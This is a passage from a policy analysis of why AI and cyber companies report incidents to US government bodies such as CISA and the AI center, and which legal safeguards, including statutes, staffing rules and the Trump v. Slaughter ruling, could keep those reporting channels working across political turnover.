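The inequality also explains why near-misses are so hard to collect. Nothing has gone badly wrong, so the company needs little help. If B is only 20 and everything else matches the reliable service, the company gets 18 − 10 = 8, which is less than the cost of reporting, so it would not report the near-miss. If legal protection halved L to 100, the company would get 18 − 5 = 13 and report. Without that protection, even certain help (p = 1) would raise the 8 only to 10, which equals the cost of reporting, so protection would do more here than extra responders.

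Protection could also make up for a weaker service. In the bottom row of the table, halving L would bring the result to 50 − 25 = 25, enough to make reporting worthwhile. This is the best argument for the task force's reported plan to limit liability. Companies act on their own estimates of L, so protection works only if they believe it will last as long as the information can hurt them. They also have to estimate p and q from their own experience and what others tell them, because CISA does not publish how often or how fast it helps.

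### How long the channel will last

Before it has anything to report, a company also has to decide whether to put work into a reporting channel. It may need to agree legal terms, get security clearances for its staff, run exercises and get to know the government analysts. This preparation is useful only while the channel lasts.

Suppose a working channel is worth b a year to the company, and at the end of each year has a probability s of surviving into the next. The first year is worth b, the second is worth sb on average because the channel may be gone by then, the third is worth s²b, and so on. The sum is

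b + sb + s²b + … = b/(1 − s)

The channel is worth 10b if s is 0.9, but only 2b if s is 0.5. A company that had to spend 4b to set it up would do so only in the first case, even though the service would be equally good on opening day in both. Value falls fastest when s is high. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, from 10b to 5b.

For the AI center, the answer depends on whether the unit itself or its original arrangement with companies has to survive. The unit has survived two changes of name and several changes of leader, which suggests that its odds of survival, s, are high. But a company that cares about who can see its files, and for what purpose, might think that the arrangement it signed up to in 2024 has already ended. The formula also assumes that the odds are the same every year, when they are probably worst just after a change of president. It further assumes that a company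 loses its whole investment when a channel closes, but the company would recover part of it if a successor kept the files safe and honoured the old promises.

### What the inequality leaves out

When the law requires reporting, a company that expects a penalty for failing to report may report even when pB − qL is negative. But the fine alone may not be enough. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of one year's revenue, so the publicity and any lawsuits would probably matter more.

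Staying silent can hurt a company even when it has no legal duty to report. Someone else may discover the incident first, and a company that seems to have hidden it will usually be in a worse position than one that came forward. Michael's threat of export controls adds another possible risk. These risks make reporting more attractive than the inequality implies, but a company that reports out of fear may write as little as it can.

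The largest omission is the benefit to others, because B counts only what the company gets back. Most of the value of a warning goes to those who have not yet had the incident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reporting would leave a developer 10 worse off on balance but each of ten competitors 20 better off. Society would gain 190, but a self-interested developer would still not report. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, urges policymakers to tie cyber reporting to public policy purposes. From that point of view, a rule that looks like a burden to each company can be worth having for all of them, provided someone uses the reports to warn the others.

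Public spirit can close some of the gap. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications without any clear federal duty to do so. It may have thought that others ought to know, or expected the State Department to find out eventually. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company reasons to disclose problems early. The consequences of its report will influence other developers, who saw the White House respond within days with a demand on the whole industry and a warning, quoted by Stan, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The next developer will have reason to raise its estimate of p if the government uses the first reports mainly to help others avoid the same mistake, but will raise q if the government uses them mainly to punish.

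## Which safeguards against political turnover work

Before relying on a government reporting channel, a company needs to know what would keep the channel working under the next president. The broadest safeguards, a founding statute and a director's post that requires Senate approval, have done little since 2025. CISA had both and still lost a third of its staff, while the AI center had neither and kept testing models. Narrower rules that cover one service or one promise have a better record, though Congress has tried fewer of them.

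| Safeguard in January 2025 | CISA | AI center |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Yes | No |
| Own budget accounts | Yes | No |
| Minimum staffing set by law | No | No |
| Senate confirmation of the head | Yes | No |
| Fixed term for the head | No | No |
| Civil service protection | Yes, weaker for new staff | Yes, but most staff were new |

### What CISA's statute protected

The two bodies differ in much more than their legal basis. President Trump associated CISA with a dispute over the 2020 election, while the AI center was cheap, useful for studying Chinese models and popular with the companies it tested. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the center's survival reflected "bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups, and the public", according to MacKenzie. But the center lost directors and had to stop publishing some of its work. A statute is therefore neither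 enough to protect a body nor always necessary, though two cases are too few to show how much a statute helps.

The law says that CISA's cybersecurity center "shall maintain" incident response teams, and CISA kept that work going. The administration ended the Cyber Safety Review Board, which rested on an executive order; the council for private meetings with infrastructure companies, which rested on a department notice; and the subsidy for the states' information-sharing center, which rested on a funding agreement. Officials could end all three without a vote in Congress.

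A specific legal duty seems to help, although Congress tends to write such duties for work that any administration would want to keep. CISA's vaguer duty to keep in touch with outside organisations did little to protect the division responsible for it.

Even a specific statute may do more to help Congress restore an office than to prevent its closure. According to *Homeland Security*, a summary of the 2026 funding bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the administration "shuttered" two DHS offices in 2025, one for civil rights and one that helps people with immigration applications. Congress had provided for both in law. It included money for them in the 2026 bill, but people who needed their help in the meantime had to do without it.

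The statute also did not guarantee CISA its usual place in the government's response to new threats. Axios reported in spring 2026 that CISA was not among the agencies with initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A draft executive order would have had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with CISA's help, although CISA had until then played the central role in warning about exploitable flaws.

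### Research on agency survival and departures

Government agencies close more often than political scientists once thought. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 US government organisations that existed in 1923 (85%) still existed in 1973. But comparing only those two years misses every agency that the government created and closed between them.

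In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed. Political turnover was one of the main causes, because an agency is more likely to be closed when its opponents take power. In later work, Lewis found that agencies more insulated from presidential control tended to last longer.

Whether an agency has closed is a crude measure for someone with an incident to report, because CISA and the AI center both count as having survived even though much has changed at both since 2025.

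Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021). They found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after a new president took office, especially if their agency's outlook differed from the president's. They also found signs that vacancies at the top encouraged people one level down to stay in the hope of promotion.

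CISA would therefore probably have lost some experienced leaders in 2025 even without buyouts. But ordinary turnover after an election does not explain why it also lost so many junior staff. Staff presumably had less hope of promotion than usual, because DHS planned to abolish many of the vacant jobs.

### Budget lines and staffing minimums

CISA's separate budget accounts made the proposed cut for 2026 easy to see, and Congress rejected almost half of it. The accounts gave less protection in spring 2025, when most of the staff left. From 15 March that year, DHS operated under a full-year continuing resolution, only the second in its history. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, such a law comes without the report in which Congress normally tells a department how to divide its money among programmes. DHS therefore had fewer spending instructions while it was encouraging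 people to leave.

Congress tried to be more specific in 2026. The statement accompanying the funding bill says that CISA "shall maintain a workforce consistent with the personnel and FTE funded" by the act, according to Nextgov/FCW. This is stricter than the requirement for "sufficient" staff because it ties the size of the workforce to the funding. But the statement does not have the force of law, and in June CISA still had about a third fewer employees than its funding could support.

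U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–86* (2026), the funding act, sets a legal baseline for staffing. DHS must measure later increases and decreases from the first monthly staffing report it submits under the act. This may help prevent further losses, but the act came after most of CISA's staff had left, so the baseline also makes the smaller workforce the norm.

The same act contains stronger tools. For the Secretary's office, it makes the amounts in an accompanying table legally binding and withholds $5 million until DHS answers lawmakers' written questions from budget hearings. Congress could use both methods for incident response by writing into the act how many posts CISA must staff around the clock, and withholding some of the Secretary's money until the agency fills them.

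A legal staffing minimum might lead CISA to fill posts with people who are not ready for them, or to treat the minimum as a target and cut every post above it. The number could also become outdated as AI agents take over some of the analysts' work, but Congress passes a funding act most years and could revise the number each time.

### Keeping the desk open during a funding lapse

The emergency exception to the shutdown rules was one of the more successful safeguards. It let CISA plan to keep its operations center open through three funding lapses in fiscal 2026, because it applies to urgent work whether or not the administration supports that work. However, it covers only a minority of CISA's staff, who initially had to work without pay.

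Funding that lasts more than a year could solve the pay problem, because an agency can normally keep spending it when a new fiscal year begins without an appropriation. Congress already provides some DHS funding this way. Under the act that funded CISA's operations for 2026, that money expired at the end of September, but DHS's intelligence and situational awareness offices got another year to spend $121 million of their $341 million.

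At $250,000 a person, a 20-person response desk costs $5 million a year. Paying its staff through all three funding lapses in fiscal 2026 would have cost about $1.7 million, less than 0.1% of the agency's budget.

Multi-year funding would not have prevented the departures of 2025, which happened while CISA still had money. It also slightly reduces Congress's influence over an office, because the office does not need new money every year.

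### Senate confirmation, fixed terms and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Senate confirmation has not given CISA stable leadership. It gave individual senators some influence over the administration, but CISA had no permanent leader while they used that influence.

A fixed term would not have helped much by itself. The FBI director is appointed for ten years, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. To protect an official, the law must also limit the president's reasons for removing them, and the Supreme Court has now made such limits much harder to impose.

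In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. A statute had allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such protections for the FTC.

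CISA's director never had this protection, so the ruling did not change the job. It mainly rules out a possible reform, turning CISA into a commission whose members could serve out their terms under a hostile president.

There might still be a case for giving more independence to a service that only helped people who asked for it. The headnotes to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describe an agency as exercising executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". Helping a water utility that has asked for help barely fits that description. But CISA can also issue subpoenas, and it will be able to enforce compulsory reporting, so Congress would have to separate its assistance work from its enforcement work. Even then the argument might fail, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power and said it was overruling whatever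 remained of the 1935 decision.

On the same day, the Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an incident response service lacks.

The Court did not settle the rules for "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official who answers to the president. The head of the AI center may be one, so it is unclear whether a president could personally dismiss a director whom the Commerce Secretary had appointed, or whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. In practice, Collin Burns lost the job within days in April 2026, and the White House appears to have brought this about without a legal argument.

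The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also require a commission to have a quorum before acting, as the National Transportation Safety Board must. That may suit a body that investigates accidents over many months, but an engineer whose pumps have been hacked cannot wait for a vote. A president could also stop the commission's work by leaving seats empty.

Congress may also create independent bodies to help with its own work, according to the headnotes, so it could set up a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board within the legislative branch. The board could study incidents and publish lessons without running the emergency response.

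### Protection for ordinary staff

Civil service rules limit the government's power to dismiss people without good reason, but they did little to protect CISA's staffing because most of those who left had accepted buyouts. A rule against disruptive transfers would have better protected the ransomware warning programme, which depended on one employee. Such a rule could restrict moves out of essential response jobs, or require the agency to train a replacement first.

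*Slaughter* may also weaken the existing rules. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. The Congressional Research Service also thinks the ruling may affect those protections. The Court has not decided that question, so staff still have them. But a specialist considering a government job has one more reason to doubt how long the protections will last.

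### Bills to write the AI center into law

Members of both parties want to establish the AI center in law. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026 (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, MeriTalk reported, but it never became law. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte in June 2026.

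Obernolte's bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), shows how much a statute can leave for officials to decide. The table compares the bill with what has happened to the center since 2025.

| What happened | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Officials changed the center's name and tasks | Partly: it fixes a name and lists duties, but the director can add others |
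| Two directors left within four months | No: the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term |
| Officials stopped some publications | No: the director "may" publish evaluations |
| Staff began reporting informally to the White House | No, but it gives the director a formal role in White House AI policy |
| The budget stayed at about $10 million | Not by itself: it permits $20 million a year but provides nothing |

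Under the bill, the center would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would be its fourth name and would bring back the abbreviation CAISI with a different meaning.

Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on expert staff. The bill lets the Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Higher pay could help the center compete with AI companies, but 15 people would be a small staff if the center also had to answer urgent calls.

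The bill's confidentiality rule is more useful. It makes information that AI developers give the center exempt from public records requests and prevents the center from publishing it without the developers' consent. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer's related activities. A company could still rely on these protections after the director who made the original promise had left.

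However, the rule covers information "shared with or provided to" the director, which may not include what the center discovers in its own tests. It also refers only to regulation, so the Pentagon could perhaps still use the information in a contract dispute, such as the one in which it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The whole section of law, apparently including the confidentiality rule, would expire after five years, so a developer that sent a sensitive report in the fourth year would have a clear promise for only one more year.

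The bill would have the center support the exchange of information about risks, but it does not create a standing incident response function. A separate bill that the committee approved would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, but neither bill requires overnight staffing.

A broader draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would also write the center into law. The Commerce Secretary would again choose its director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). If the draft's suspension of state laws covered the reporting rules in California and New York, developers would lose their clearest reporting duties. To avoid a gap, any federal replacement would have to take effect the day the suspension began.

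Cantwell went further in October with a framework that would require developers to report safety incidents to the government (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The framework has no legislative text yet and leaves the penalties undecided. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee when Democrats take control in January, which would give the proposal a better chance of becoming a bill.

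### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute also sits inside a government department and has no founding statute. A Conservative government set it up in November 2023, and it continued after Labour won power in July 2024. In February 2025, four months before the first American renaming, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. The department said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The department also announced a team to work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI.

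British ministers therefore changed their institute's emphasis much as Lutnick changed that of the American institute. But the British institute did not have the American institute's rapid changes of director, and its budget is much larger.

Formal independence cannot explain the difference, because neither institute has much of it. Britain's institute probably benefited from support from both main parties, ministers' interest in the work, and a tradition of keeping officials in their jobs when the government changes. A statute might give less protection in Britain, where a government with a parliamentary majority can usually change the law.

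The British institute is some evidence that a body inside a department can be reliable. But it has been through only one change of governing party, and both governments valued it. Unlike CISA, it has not yet had to work under political leaders who distrust it.

### The case for political control

Supporters of *Slaughter* see the president's power to fire officials at will as a democratic safeguard. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argues that protecting FTC members from removal let them set policy and bring cases affecting millions of people "with no meaningful check on their power". Caruso writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal group that favours limits on government agencies.

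The argument has some force for CISA. Republican voters had reason to object to its work with social media companies on false claims about elections, and a fully independent CISA could have continued that work after their party won. Political control also allows a government to correct its mistakes. The administration that shrank CISA later approved more than 300 new hires, and voters can hold a president responsible if the agency fails in a crisis.

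Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, wrote that the majority had given the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had expected the president to control them. Companies that gave information to one administration might similarly say they would have shared less if they had expected the next one to control it.

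The democratic argument is strongest for open decisions about what an agency should do. It is much weaker for the unannounced order that transferred the only person sending ransomware warnings, because voters did not know about the order and DHS did not claim that voters wanted the warnings to stop.

### What Congress could protect

Congress could protect the parts of incident response that people rely on during an emergency or after sending a report, and leave the rest to elected officials.

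| Part of the service | Possible protection | What officials could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports already received | Lasting limits on who may see and use them | The terms for future reports |
| Round-the-clock desk | A minimum number of posts and multi-year money | Its leaders and priorities |
| Warnings to likely victims | A trained deputy and a handover before any transfer | Who does the job |
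| Assessments, training and exercises | Several months' notice before they end | Whether to offer them |

The first protection, which would stop officials from using old reports for a new purpose, would take the least power away from a new administration. A president who disliked CISA's agreement with companies could still offer different terms for future reports. The protection would need exceptions, for example to prevent a death or investigate a serious crime, and companies would need to know about them before reporting.

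A notice period would also leave the final decision with elected officials. The law already requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to certify 60 days in advance that moving functions between CISA's divisions is necessary. A similar rule for ending services would have given companies that used the council for private meetings time to make other arrangements. Keeping an unwanted service running for a few more months would cost the government some money.

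Staffing is harder to protect than confidentiality. Congress could let a company sue if officials misused its report, and a judge could order them to stop. Courts could do less about a staffing shortage, because they cannot easily supply experienced analysts for a night shift, and a utility that got no answer might struggle to prove that more staff would have prevented the damage. Enforcing a staffing minimum would therefore fall mainly to Congress, which would have to notice the shortage and be willing to withhold money from the department responsible.
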